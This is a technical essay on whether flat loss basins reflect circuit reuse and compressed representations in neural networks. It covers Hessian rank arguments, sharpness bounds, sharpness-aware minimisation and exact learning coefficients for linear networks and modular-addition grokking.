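Another objection is that the rank of the Hessian is only guaranteed to equal the rank of G at a perfect fit. Becker-Kahn asked whether the outputs might change while the loss stays constant, and Hebbar agreed that this can happen at an imperfect minimum, though he thought it extremely rare. Hebbar had also mostly ignored classification. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger, so it never reaches a perfect fit. Language models use the same loss, and the second sum in their Hessian does not vanish exactly.

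Becker-Kahn noted that the argument suits networks with more parameters than training examples, but the reverse is common. When the number of training examples, n, exceeds the number of parameters, N, the gradients are always dependent, because an N-dimensional space can't contain more than N independent vectors. Their dependence therefore gives no information about the solution. Merging gradients lowers the upper bound on the rank only if it leaves fewer than N distinct ones. For example, if a network with 300 parameters gives 500 of its 1,000 training inputs the same gradient, up to 501 distinct gradients remain, and they may still span all 300 dimensions. Hebbar accepted the point and said he should have stated the restriction at the start.

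Lucius Bushnaq objected in a comment on Hebbar's post that the number of flat directions leaves out too much. Once the parameters have a prior, he argued, it makes a large difference whether a curved direction is extremely steep or half as wide as the prior. The formula for a direction's penalty gives 0.7 nats for a direction half as wide as the prior and 6.9 nats for one a thousandth as wide, but each adds one to the rank.

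Becker-Kahn's broadest criticism was that the mathematics holds for almost any smooth function. He thought a few lines of calculus that use nothing about layers, initialisation or gradient descent were unlikely to reveal much about deep learning. Hebbar replied that the written part of the post was only groundwork, and that the claim specific to networks, about a kind of degeneracy in ReLU networks, was in an accompanying video. That defence is partly fair, since merging and inactive neurons do depend on the layered structure. But a higher-dimensional solution set matters only if training is more likely to end there, and in Hebbar's own experiments on very small networks the dimension was a poor predictor.

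Hebbar later judged that the post as a whole had not held up well. He no longer believed that the precise form of his claim was relevant to practical networks. An approximate form, with something like a low determinant instead of low rank, seemed salvageable to him, but he doubted its value because he thought he had found better ways to frame the idea.

Two inputs are enough to show the approximate form. If their gradients have equal length and meet at an angle φ, the product of the two curvatures is proportional to sin²φ. The rank is 2 at every angle except 0° and 180°, but at about 6° the product is a hundredth of its value at a right angle, and the basin has ten times the volume. So inputs that a network represents as nearly the same can broaden the basin even though no curvature is zero. *Hessian and basin volume*, a follow-up post by Hebbar, uses the earlier volume formula for a bowl,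 in which the product of the curvatures is the determinant of the Hessian. Since real networks nearly always have some zero curvatures, the post adds a small constant to each curvature, so that a flat direction counts as very wide instead of infinitely wide. This version also answers Bushnaq's objection, because it accounts for the steepness of every direction.

### How merging differs from reuse

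Merging and reuse both limit the rank of G, which has a row for each parameter and a column for each training input. The rank cannot exceed the number of non-zero rows or the number of distinct columns. Reuse can leave the weights outside the shared circuit without effect, so that their rows contain only zeros, while merging makes some columns equal.

A reused circuit can therefore save parameters without discarding information about the inputs. In the earlier example, there are 20 tasks with 50 examples each, and the computation needs 10 parameters. If the interfaces need no parameters, the behavioural gradients of the shared solution span at most 10 dimensions, even if all 1,000 inputs have different activations at every layer. With separate circuits, they can span 200. If there were only five training inputs in total, the gradients of either solution could span at most five dimensions,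 and reuse might not reduce that number, although merging inputs could.

Reusing a circuit often requires the network to keep its inputs distinct. In an adder, for example, 3 + 4 and 6 + 8 pass through the same weights, but the circuit couldn't give different answers if they arrived as the same activations. A question about prices and a question about dates may contain the same two numbers and so produce the same activations inside the adder. The network still has to record elsewhere whether the answer is an amount of money or a day of the month, so the layer as a whole has not merged the two questions, and Hebbar's argument doesn't apply to them.

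Inputs can also merge without sharing any circuits beforehand. For example, a network might memorise its training pictures of cats with one detector neuron for each picture, and every detector might send the same value to a single "cat" neuron. All the pictures then have identical activations from that neuron on. But each detector's weights appear only in the gradient of its own picture, so the gradients are all independent, and discarding information at the end of these separate circuits does not lower the rank. This is consistent with Hebbar's remark that information lost early is the most likely to produce dependence.

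An ideal network for Baxter's bit-counting tasks would reduce the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits to 11 counts, discarding the order of the bits. Every task would then use the same counting circuit, and the 11 counts would remain distinct.

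## Do low-dimensional representations and flat basins go together?

Hebbar's rank argument divides the directions in parameter space into curved and flat, but the curvatures of a trained network are rarely exactly zero. His argument compares the columns of the matrix G, one for each training input. Comparing the rows, one for each parameter, allows for degrees of flatness and connects curvature to the dimension of a representation, the number of linearly independent directions that a layer's activations span over the training data.

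### Independent features and their sizes

Each row of G lists how much the output on each training input changes when one parameter increases slightly. A row is therefore a function of the input, and some interpretability researchers call these functions the network's features. At a perfect fit under mean squared error, the Hessian is 2GGᵀ/n. Its entry for two parameters is twice the inner product of their features. This inner product is the average of the two features' product over the training inputs. To second order, the breadth of the basin depends on how many linearly independent features there are and how large they are.

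For example, the function f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x has the features 1, x and cos x, and the Hessian of its loss is twice this table of averages.

| | 1 | x | cos x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | mean of x | mean of cos x |
| x | mean of x | mean of x² | mean of x cos x |
| cos x | mean of cos x | mean of x cos x | mean of cos² x |

If the inputs lie evenly between −π and π, the features are orthogonal, so every entry off the diagonal is zero. The curvatures are then twice the features' mean squares, or 2, 6.6 and 1. If the inputs lie evenly between −1 and 1, cos x varies only between 0.54 and 1. It is then close to the constant feature, so increasing θ₀ by 1 and reducing θ₂ by about 1.2 changes the outputs very little. The curvatures are 3.4, 0.67 and 0.022. The rank is 3 in both cases, but with 1,000 examples the earlier cost formula gives 11.7 nats for the wide range and 8.9 for the narrow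 one. If the training inputs take only two different values, the three features are linearly dependent and one curvature is exactly zero.

This account is weak because "feature" only means an entry of the gradient. The features in the example don't depend on the parameters, because the function is linear in them. But in the network that multiplies x by a and then by b, the features are bx and ax, which change as the weights change. Features in this sense also don't have to be recognisable properties of the input, such as a curve in an image, so counting independent gradient entries is not the same as counting the things an interpretability researcher would find in the network. The simple table of inner products also assumes squared error. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, another loss can weight a network's outputs differently in the Hessian.

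### Activations, derivatives and synchronised neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues relate the gradient entries to a network's internal structure by splitting each one into two factors. Consider the weight Wᵢⱼ from neuron j in one layer to neuron i in the next. Let zⱼ be the activation of neuron j, and let pᵢ be the preactivation of neuron i, the weighted sum that it receives before applying its nonlinear function. A small increase in the weight changes pᵢ in proportion to zⱼ, and the output then changes in proportion to its derivative with respect to pᵢ:

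∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂f/∂pᵢ) · zⱼ.

The activation comes from running the network forwards, and the derivative comes from backpropagation, which works backwards from the output. If either the activations or the derivatives are linearly dependent, gradient entries are linearly dependent too.

Suppose that neuron A's activation equals the sum of neuron B's and neuron C's on every training input. A neuron in the next layer can then increase its weight from A and reduce its weights from B and C by the same amount, however large, without changing its preactivation on those inputs. Every neuron in the next layer can do this independently, so each linear dependence among a layer's activations adds one free direction in parameter space for each neuron in the next layer.

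The derivatives can be dependent as well. For example, raising two preactivations by the same amount might have exactly opposite effects on the output for every training input, to first order. Each such dependence produces as many directions of zero curvature as the earlier layer has neurons. In general these directions are flat only to second order, because the preactivations change and the derivatives can change with them. If later layers square a preactivation that is zero on all the training data, its derivative is zero, but the loss still rises with the fourth power of the change. In a ReLU network the later layers are linear until some neuron switches on or off, so moving a small distance along one of these directions within a single weight matrix does not change the loss at all, unless a neuron is exactly at its switching point. Simultaneous changes to later weights can still interact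 with such a move.

ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same training inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronised, allow further weight changes that leave the network's outputs on the training data unchanged. While these neurons are on, their incoming and outgoing weights act as a single matrix product, so a change to the outgoing weights can undo a mixing of the incoming weights, as long as the mixing doesn't change which inputs switch the neurons on. A block of s synchronised neurons has s² free directions of this kind if their preactivations are linearly independent. Of these, s are the ordinary rescalings that every ReLU neuron allows. If a whole layer is synchronised, it performs no nonlinear computation on the training data and adds almost nothing to the effective parameter count.

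As an illustration, take two successive layers of 100 neurons, with 10,000 weights between them.

| Structure on the training data | Free directions |
|---|---|
| Activations of the first layer span 90 dimensions | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Derivatives for the second layer span 95 dimensions | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| The second layer has five synchronised blocks of four neurons | 5 × 4² = 80 |

The activations and derivatives share 10 × 5 = 50 free directions, so together they give 1,450 and leave at most 90 × 95 = 8,550 curved ones. The synchronised blocks also involve the next weight matrix, and 20 of their 80 free directions are ordinary rescalings. The count grows with the square of the block size, so a single block of 20 would have 400 free directions instead of 80. If the network has one output and fewer than 8,550 training inputs, the number of inputs limits the rank more tightly, as in Hebbar's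 argument.

Exact dependence is as rare in trained networks as exactly zero curvature, but approximate dependence is often sufficient. If the activations have a root-mean-square size of s along some direction, changing a weight attached to that direction by δ shifts a preactivation by about δs and raises the loss by about δ²s². If the tolerance for loss increases is 0.0001 and s is 0.01, the weight can change by about 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat activation components smaller than the square root of the tolerance as absent.

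Weights that can vary without changing the training loss can still affect the network's output on new inputs. Weight decay reduces this risk by pushing these weights to zero, so that the network ignores activation directions that were unused on the training data.

Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have a similar synchronisation. Their attention heads determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. If two heads in the same layer always attend in the same pattern, they can exchange parts of their remaining weights. For heads of width d, this adds 2d² free directions, or 8,192 when d is 64. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider their list of three sources of free parameters complete.

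### What reuse frees and what it doesn't

These counts help show how many weights reuse leaves over, though applying them to reuse takes some inference. Suppose a layer of 200 neurons lies between two layers of 100 and handles 20 tasks. With separate circuits, each task uses ten of the neurons. With a shared circuit, the same ten neurons serve every task and the other 190 are idle. If the idle neurons are off on every training input, their activations are zero, which frees their outgoing weights. The derivatives with respect to their preactivations are also zero, which frees their incoming weights for as long as the neurons stay off. Each idle neuron has 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, so this frees 190 × 200 = 38,000 weights in total. Reuse therefore produces dependence among both activations and derivatives, but only if the leftover neurons are idle. If they are used for something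 else, the network gains capacity and its basin may be no broader.

Reuse doesn't produce synchronised neurons, because synchronised neurons must be on for exactly the same training inputs. Giving a circuit more tasks can break synchronisation but not create it. Separate circuits may even have more synchronisation than a shared one. If all ten neurons of each separate circuit are on whenever its task occurs and off otherwise, each circuit is a synchronised block with up to 100 free directions. The 20 blocks then have up to 2,000 in total, while the shared circuit has at most 100. In this example, the free directions from idle neurons easily make up for the difference.

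By the same counts, separate circuits fix many more parameters than a shared one only when they are active on different inputs, for instance when one adder handles prices and another handles dates. If two identical adders both ran on every input, each neuron in one would have a twin in the other with the same activation. The network could then shift weight between the twins without changing its output, so the pair would fix little more than one adder does.

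Merging inputs lowers the dimension of a representation. The ideal network for Baxter's bit-counting tasks maps 1,024 strings to 11 counts, so a layer after the merge has at most 11 different activation vectors, which span at most 11 dimensions. If that layer and the next both have 100 neurons, the weights between them can change in at least 89 × 100 = 8,900 independent directions without affecting the network's output on any of the strings.

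But a representation can be low-dimensional without merging different inputs. For example, a layer can map a thousand different numbers to distinct points on a line through the origin, and its activations then span only one dimension. This matters for reuse because an adder must distinguish its inputs, and it can do so while leaving many parameters free if it represents numbers in a few dimensions.

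### From a flat basin to a less sensitive network

Dependent activations make a basin flatter, but this doesn't imply that flat basins have dependent activations. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive a related result in that direction. Their derivation starts from the fact that an input x and the first-layer weight matrix W affect the rest of a network only through their product Wx.

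Let J be the gradient of a single output with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to the weights is Jxᵀ in matrix form, so its size is |J|·|x|. The gradient with respect to the input is WᵀJ, and its size is at most ‖W‖·|J|, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Combining the two gives

|∇ₓf| ≤ (‖W‖/|x|) · |∇_W f|.

If small changes to the first-layer weights hardly affect the output, small changes to the input can't affect it much either, unless those weights are large or the input is small.

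The sharpness S, here the sum of all the curvatures, provides the connection to the basin. If the loss is half the mean squared error and the fit is perfect, S equals the average squared length of the behavioural gradients. The first-layer weights W are only some of the parameters, so the average of |∇_W f|² is at most S.

Chen, Shea-Brown and Recanatesi (2023), in *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Representations in Neural Networks*, extend the bound to networks with several outputs. They also replace the length of the smallest input, which Ma and Ying used, with an average over the inputs:

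average sensitivity ≤ ‖W‖ · √(mean of 1/|x|²) · √S.

A network's sensitivity at an input is the largest change in its outputs per unit change in the input, for very small changes. For a network with one output, it is |∇ₓf|.

The network abx, trained to return its input on the examples 1 and 2, shows how the bound behaves. All three solutions below compute the same function.

| a | b | Sharpness | Bound on sensitivity | Actual sensitivity |
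|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| ½ | 2 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 2 | ½ | 10.6 | 5.2 | 1 |

The solution a = b = 1 has less than half the sharpness of a = ½, b = 2, but its bound is higher because its first-layer weight is larger. So lower sharpness gives a lower bound only if the first-layer weights don't grow enough to offset it. Chen and colleagues make the same point and argue that the bound is most useful within a single training run, where weight sizes change relatively little.

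They derive a similar bound for the factor by which a network expands or shrinks a tiny volume of inputs. Both bounds apply to how much small neighbourhoods around the training inputs contract, not to the number of directions in which the outputs vary. Chen and colleagues measure that number with the participation ratio. They add up the squares of the stretching factors, square the total, and divide it by the sum of the factors' fourth powers. A network that stretches inputs by a factor of 2 in each of two directions has a ratio of 2. A network that stretches them by 0.2 in each direction has the same ratio, although it is a tenth as sensitive.

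A representation can have low sensitivity around each input and still be high-dimensional overall. For example, a layer could send each of 100 clusters of inputs to its own vector, with all the vectors at right angles. Small changes within a cluster would then have no effect, but the layer's activations would span 100 dimensions. The parameter counts of Bushnaq and colleagues depend on this overall dimension rather than on the sensitivity around each input.

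Sharpness measures changes in the output, so it can't constrain changes in a hidden representation that don't affect the output. For the last hidden layer, Chen and colleagues' bound works only if the layer has no more neurons than the network has outputs. Language models often meet this condition because they have an output for each entry in a large vocabulary, but many small image classifiers don't.

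### Sharpness and compression in trained networks

An upper bound can be too loose to predict anything, so the relationship also needs testing. Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on images of clothing and a convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They found a strong correlation between the average size of the parameter gradients and the average size of the input gradients. Training with large steps and small batches of examples tended to make both smaller.

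Chen and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with squared error, using three step sizes and three batch sizes. Once the loss was very low, sharpness and sensitivity fell together. Larger step sizes gave lower sharpness and stronger compression. But with batches of 32, sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 steps while the local volume kept shrinking, so something other than sharpness must also compress representations. The participation ratio fell as the loss approached zero, but sharpness didn't explain its later changes.

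They then trained 100 networks for each of three combinations of architecture and data, varying the step size, batch size and starting weights. Sharpness correlated positively with sensitivity and with local volume in all three. But in the fully connected networks, sensitivity correlated negatively with its full upper bound, because the bound multiplies sharpness by the size of the first-layer weights. Most of the looseness in the bound came from replacing the first-layer gradient with the gradient for all parameters. When they instead added up the sensitivity to the input of every layer and used a bound that includes every layer's weights, the two correlated positively in all the experiments.

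Chen and colleagues' broadest test used 181 pretrained vision transformers and related models, which differed in architecture, training data and training method. When measuring sharpness, they disturbed each weight in proportion to its magnitude to account for differences in weight size, and they scaled sensitivity by the size of the input. Models with lower sharpness generally had lower sensitivity, but the MobileViT models and two FastViT models formed clusters away from the trend. Without the scaling, the correlation was absent. The theory assumes a nearly perfect fit under squared error, but these models weren't trained for this comparison. Chen and colleagues added a sigmoid function to the models' outputs and applied squared error afterwards. The result supports a general association between flatness and low sensitivity more than it tests the bound itself.

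In the VGG-11 experiment, sharpness on test images rose during training instead of falling, and it was highest for the images the network misclassified. The local volume still shrank. Flatness on the training data therefore does not guarantee flatness on new data, even from the same source.

Chen and colleagues conclude in the version of *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Neural Representations* published in 2026 that sharpness is fundamentally a measure of compression and not directly of generalisation. Sharpness correlated more closely with their compression measures than with the gap between training and test performance. They point out that a network may need to ignore typing errors in a question but must still answer differently when the question asks for a different fact.

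### Training for flatness directly

In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) describe the idea that flat solutions are simple as a folklore intuition whose connection to low-rank models is poorly understood. This connection is easier to study in deep linear networks. *What Is the Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization?* (2023) considers which zero-loss solutions of these networks have the smallest total curvature.

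A small example shows how minimising sharpness can favour a simpler solution. Suppose a network computes a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and its only training input is (1, 2) with the label 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness is a₁² + b₁² + 4(a₂² + b₂²). Since a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, the lowest sharpness for given products c₁ = a₁b₁ and c₂ = a₂b₂ is 2|c₁| + 8|c₂|. A perfect fit requires c₁ + 2c₂ = 2. The flattest solution has c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 0, so it does not use the second input, and its sharpness is 4. The flattest solution that uses only the second input has a sharpness of 8. Both solutions have the same local learning coefficient and an effective parameter count of 1, because the single example imposes one constraint. The preference for the simpler solution therefore comes from its lower curvature.

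Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, studied how training that favours flat regions affects larger networks. Each step of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point. The researchers measured a layer's feature rank as the number of principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to account for 99% of the variance in its activations.

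They found the following feature ranks for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are vision transformers, and Mixer-B/16 is an image model without attention.

| Model | Training | Halfway through the network | Three-quarters through | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 412 | 467 | 680 |
| ViT-B/16 | SAM | 346 | 426 | 617 |
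| ViT-B/32 | Standard | 390 | 484 | 672 |
| ViT-B/32 | SAM | 362 | 440 | 654 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Standard | 425 | 301 | 695 |
| Mixer-B/16 | SAM | 369 | 477 | 620 |

SAM lowered the rank everywhere except three-quarters of the way through Mixer-B/16, where the rank rose by more than half. In smaller convolutional networks, the rank fell steadily as ρ increased, but test error fell and then rose, so the networks with the lowest rank didn't have the lowest test error.

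Andriushchenko and colleagues identified the mechanism in a two-layer ReLU network. To first order in ρ, SAM minimises the loss plus ρ times the length of the loss gradient. That length depends partly on the activations, because each activation is the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's outgoing weight. Every update therefore includes a component that lowers the preactivation of each active neuron in proportion to its activation. A neuron the network doesn't need can end up inactive on every training input. The effect is strongest early in training, when the loss is high.

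They tested this on a network with three inputs and 100 hidden neurons, trained to reproduce the outputs of a network with three hidden neurons. SAM reduced the feature rank from 19 to 4, using a stricter threshold of 99.99% of the variance. At the largest value of ρ, only 10 neurons were active on any training example. Each of the 90 idle neurons had three incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so 360 of the network's 400 weights were free to vary while those neurons stayed off. Here, a method designed to lower curvature also lowered the effective parameter count. Weight decay doesn't explain the result, since the total size of the weights increased with ρ.

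The mechanism explains less of the reduction in rank in deep networks. In one version of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, SAM reduced the share of active neurons in the last block from 100% to 77%, but the trends in rank and in active neurons didn't match closely. In a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, the number of active neurons didn't fall, and most of the reduction in rank came from the attention layers. A lower feature rank is also limited evidence of free parameters, because the components that the measure leaves out can still hold 1% of the variance, so a lower rank doesn't mean that the activations are linearly dependent.

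Andriushchenko and colleagues also forced the last layers of the image and caption networks to have low rank, without using SAM. The image retrieval error fell from 23.3% to 22.7%, while the text retrieval error rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM lowered the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. They concluded that low-rank features are a useful side effect of SAM on natural data and don't explain why it improves generalisation.

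## What do the cases that can be solved exactly show?

Feature rank and sharpness are indirect signs of how many parameters a solution fixes. For a few kinds of network, theory gives the learning coefficient itself. An exact formula exists for two-layer linear networks, which can represent both shared and separate circuits. The formulas for modular addition, a small task that networks often memorise before they find the rule, rest on stronger assumptions.

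### Fifty linear tasks with a shared projection

A linear network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs multiplies its input by an H × M matrix A and the result by an N × H matrix B. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because the rank of the product BA can't exceed H. If each output is the answer to a different task, the tasks can share hidden units. When the matrix that the network has to learn has rank r, all the tasks depend on the same r linear combinations of the inputs, so r hidden units are enough for all of them.

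A model's learning coefficient is the lowest local learning coefficient among its solutions. In 2005, Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe worked it out for every combination of these four numbers, as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes. Their result has four cases.

| Condition | λ |
|---|---|
| N + H < M + r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 |
| M + H < N + r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 |
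| None of these | [2(H + r)(M + N) + 2MN − (H + r)² − M² − N²]/8, plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd |

The formula gives 6 for M = 3, N = 4, H = 3 and r = 3, which agrees with the value in *Learning under Singularity* (2024). For a network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs and a target of zero, it gives 3d²/8 if d is even and (3d² + 1)/8 if d is odd. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) quotes the same values. That paper's own theorem, which also covers nonlinear networks, gives only an upper bound of d²/2 in this case, a third above the exact value when d is even.

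Suppose there are 100 inputs and 50 tasks that all depend on the same five combinations of the inputs. In the compact solution, five hidden units compute these combinations with 500 weights, and each task has five interface parameters (its output weights), 250 in total. The output weights can undo any invertible mixing of the five hidden units, so 25 directions in parameter space leave the network's outputs unchanged. The effective parameter count is 500 + 250 − 25 = 725, and λ is half that, 362.5. Fifty unrelated tasks would each need 100 weights of their own, 5,000 in total, and λ would be 2,500. For T tasks, the counts are 475 + 5T with sharing and 100T without it, so sharing saves parameters when there are at least six tasks.

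These figures for sharing assume that the network has exactly five hidden units. In a wider network, the compact solution still uses five units, and the weights of all the others are zero. The table compares this solution with a separate solution to the same tasks, in which each of 50 hidden units computes the answer to one task and passes it to one output.

| Hidden units | λ, compact solution | Half the Hessian rank, compact solution | λ, separate solution |
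|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 362.5 | 362.5 | impossible |
| 50 | 1,375 | 362.5 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 2,247 | 362.5 | 2,500 |
| 145 | 2,500 | 362.5 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 362.5 | 2,500 |

At a width of 50, sharing still has a large advantage. By a width of 145, the advantage in λ has disappeared, even though the two solutions use very different numbers of units.

The reason is that the weights of a spare linear unit can't all vary freely without raising the loss. Write v for its incoming weights and u for its outgoing weights. The unit has no effect if either vector is zero. Otherwise it adds an unwanted signal to the outputs, and the loss rises in proportion to |u|²|v|². This has the same form as a²b² in the two-parameter example, with vectors in place of a and b. Most of the low-loss volume lies where the vector with fewer entries stays near zero and the other varies. The five working units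 can offset five of the 50 outgoing directions and five of the 100 incoming ones, which leaves 45 and 95. A spare unit therefore adds 45/2 = 22.5 to λ, and the 45 spare units at a width of 50 raise it from 362.5 to 1,375.

Beyond 55 units, each further unit adds less, because the spare units can also block signals jointly. Suppose that they receive s independent signals from the inputs, apart from the five that the tasks need. Their outgoing weights must then cancel all s signals. A count of dimensions gives the number of constraints on the spare weights:

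(95 − s)(H − 5 − s) + 45s.

At a width of 100, this number is lowest, at 3,769, when s is 72 or 73. Adding half of it to 362.5 gives the 2,247 in the table. So in most of the low-loss volume around the compact solution, the 95 units beyond the five working ones respond to dozens of signals rather than sitting idle, and their outgoing weights cancel every one of those signals. At a width of 145, the lowest count is 4,275, at s = 95, which brings the total number of constraints to 5,000. More width can't raise this total, since the loss depends only on the 5,000 entries of BA.

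None of this appears in the Hessian. At the compact solution, it has 725 non-zero curvatures at every width, because a small change to the spare units' weights has no effect on the loss to second order. But when a spare unit's incoming and outgoing weights both move, the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance. In the limit that defines λ, the compact solution fixes as many parameters as the separate one, but counting curvatures in a network with 1,000 hidden units would suggest that it fixes only about a seventh as many.

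This clearly contradicts the premise that leftover weights add nothing to λ. The premise holds better for ReLU neurons that are off on every training input, but linear units have no off state. Extra layers reduce what spare linear weights add to λ but don't eliminate it. Aoyagi extended the formula in 2024 to linear networks of any depth, and Lau and colleagues use that version to check their estimator. For a target of zero and layers of equal width d, λ is about 3d²/8 with two weight matrices and approaches d²/4 as the number of matrices grows.

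### Pressure towards small weights

Like limited network width, a preference for small weights can preserve the advantage of sharing, because it reduces the penalty for spare units when data is finite. Suppose that every weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and that a spare unit with 45 outgoing and 95 incoming directions adds ½|u|²|v|² to the loss, where u and v are its weights in those directions. With 1,000 examples and a prior standard deviation of 1, this unit adds about 250 nats to the free energy (the negative log marginal likelihood). With a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds only about 48, because its weights are likely to be small anyway. However, the narrower prior also puts the weights that the solution uses further out in its tails, which itself adds to the free energy.

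The compact solution also has a smaller sum of squared weights. Suppose that the answer to each of the 50 tasks is a linear combination of the inputs whose coefficient vector has length 1, and that the tasks are spread evenly over the five shared dimensions. A separate circuit for one task needs an incoming vector and an outgoing weight whose sizes multiply to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 2. Fifty such circuits therefore total at least 100, while the best shared solution totals 2√(5 × 50), or about 32. With T tasks, these minimum totals are 2T and 2√(5T). Unlike λ, they don't depend on the width, because unused weights can be zero and add nothing.

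### How well estimates match the exact values

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ for two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, trained on targets of rank r. The exact value is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so its shape was right, but both coefficients were about 13 or 14% too small. Because these networks had no spare hidden units, the test didn't cover the range where width matters.

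Estimates for a simpler model were further off. Lakkapragada also fitted polynomials, which have no redundant parameters, so λ should be about half the degree. The estimates were lower than that, and lower still when the inputs came from a shorter interval. A likely reason is that high powers are tiny on short intervals. At x = ½, the 20th power is about one millionth, so its coefficient can change a great deal before the loss noticeably rises. The degrees also went up to 1,000, but the 500 training examples can determine at most 500 coefficients. An estimate of λ is therefore closer to a count of the parameters that matter at a certain tolerance than to the exact exponent. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials may agree on a restricted interval, which would make the model singular, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have identical coefficients.

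### One rule or a lookup table

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 53, there are 2,809 pairs. A lookup table stores the answer to each pair separately, whereas a rule for addition uses the same weights for every pair.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such a rule in a small transformer. The rule represents each number a as the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding numbers then means adding angles, which also takes the remainder because angles wrap around the circle. The circuit works in three steps.

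1. The input weights turn a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. The network multiplies these together and combines the products, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. A network whose neurons square their input can do the multiplication easily, because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy.

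Networks trained on this task often show grokking. They fit the training pairs early, perform poorly on the remaining pairs for a long time, and then improve abruptly. The same network thus reaches a memorising solution first and a generalising one later, both with a training loss near zero.

Cullen and colleagues derived learning coefficients for both kinds of solution in a two-layer network with K squaring neurons. The network has 2p inputs, which mark the values of a and b, and p outputs, one for each possible answer. For the memorising solution they assume that training has hardly changed the hidden weights from their random starting values. Only the output weights then count as parameters, and the loss is quadratic in them. The result is

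λ = ½ · p · min(l, K),

where l is the number of independent patterns of activation over the data that random hidden neurons can produce. For widths between 2p − 1 and well below p², Cullen and colleagues put this value between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

For the generalising solution they let all the weights vary:

λ = ½ · K · (3p − 1).

Each neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing weights. One direction per neuron is free, because doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing weights by four leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. The formula assumes that all K neurons are active and that there is no special relationship between their contributions, so no other directions are free.

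For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give a λ between 2,782.5 and 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one. These values can't be ranked, because the memorising formula covers only the 54,272 output weights, while the generalising formula covers all 162,816 weights. Letting the hidden weights vary at the memorising solution can only raise its λ, but the formula doesn't show by how much. The values therefore don't contradict the paper's conclusion that grokking moves a network from a basin with a higher λ to one with a lower λ.

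The generalising formula also counts too much at this width, because it includes changes in the network's quadratic function that don't affect any output. Each input contains only one value of a, so a coefficient that links two different values of a has no effect. The whole table of 2,809 pairs has 148,877 output values, so there can be at most that many independent behavioural gradients, but the formula requires 161,792. For the 40% of pairs used in training, the limit is about 59,500, which corresponds to a λ of about 29,800. Cullen and colleagues call their formula a generic reference value and warn that trained networks may fall below it.

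They also give a version for solutions with fewer distinct active neurons, which replaces K with that smaller number. Under this version, a rule with up to 35 distinct neurons would have a coefficient below the lowest memorising value. But the linear example shows that such a count omits the contribution of the leftover neurons. If 35 of 1,024 neurons carry out the rule, 989 are left over, and holding the 53 outgoing weights of each at zero can add as much as 26.5 to λ. Together they could add as much as 26,000, far more than the 2,765 for the rule itself.

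Idle squaring neurons can raise λ, which also weakens an inference that Cullen and colleagues draw from their experiments. They found that the estimated λ of the final network rose in proportion to its width, although networks of every width generalised. They conclude that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant neurons, since redundant neurons would leave λ unchanged. In principle, the slope of λ against width could show whether the added neurons are active, because an active neuron adds up to 79 and an idle one at most 26.5. But the estimates can't be used for this test, since their absolute scale depends on the estimator's settings.

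### Learning coefficients measured during grokking

Measurements within a single training run avoid the mismatch between the formulas, because the network's width and the estimator stay the same. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points. Training loss fell sharply early on, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. The estimated λ, computed only from the training pairs, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply, although accuracy on the training pairs hardly changed. The pattern was similar for other moduli, widths and training settings.

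Total curvature followed the estimated λ until the end of the transition. After that, λ kept falling until it reached a plateau, while total curvature began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the directions that mattered became sharper. That fits the calculation for T tasks, in which a shared circuit has fewer curved directions but each one is steeper. A researcher who tracked only total curvature would have concluded that the network was moving to a narrower basin.

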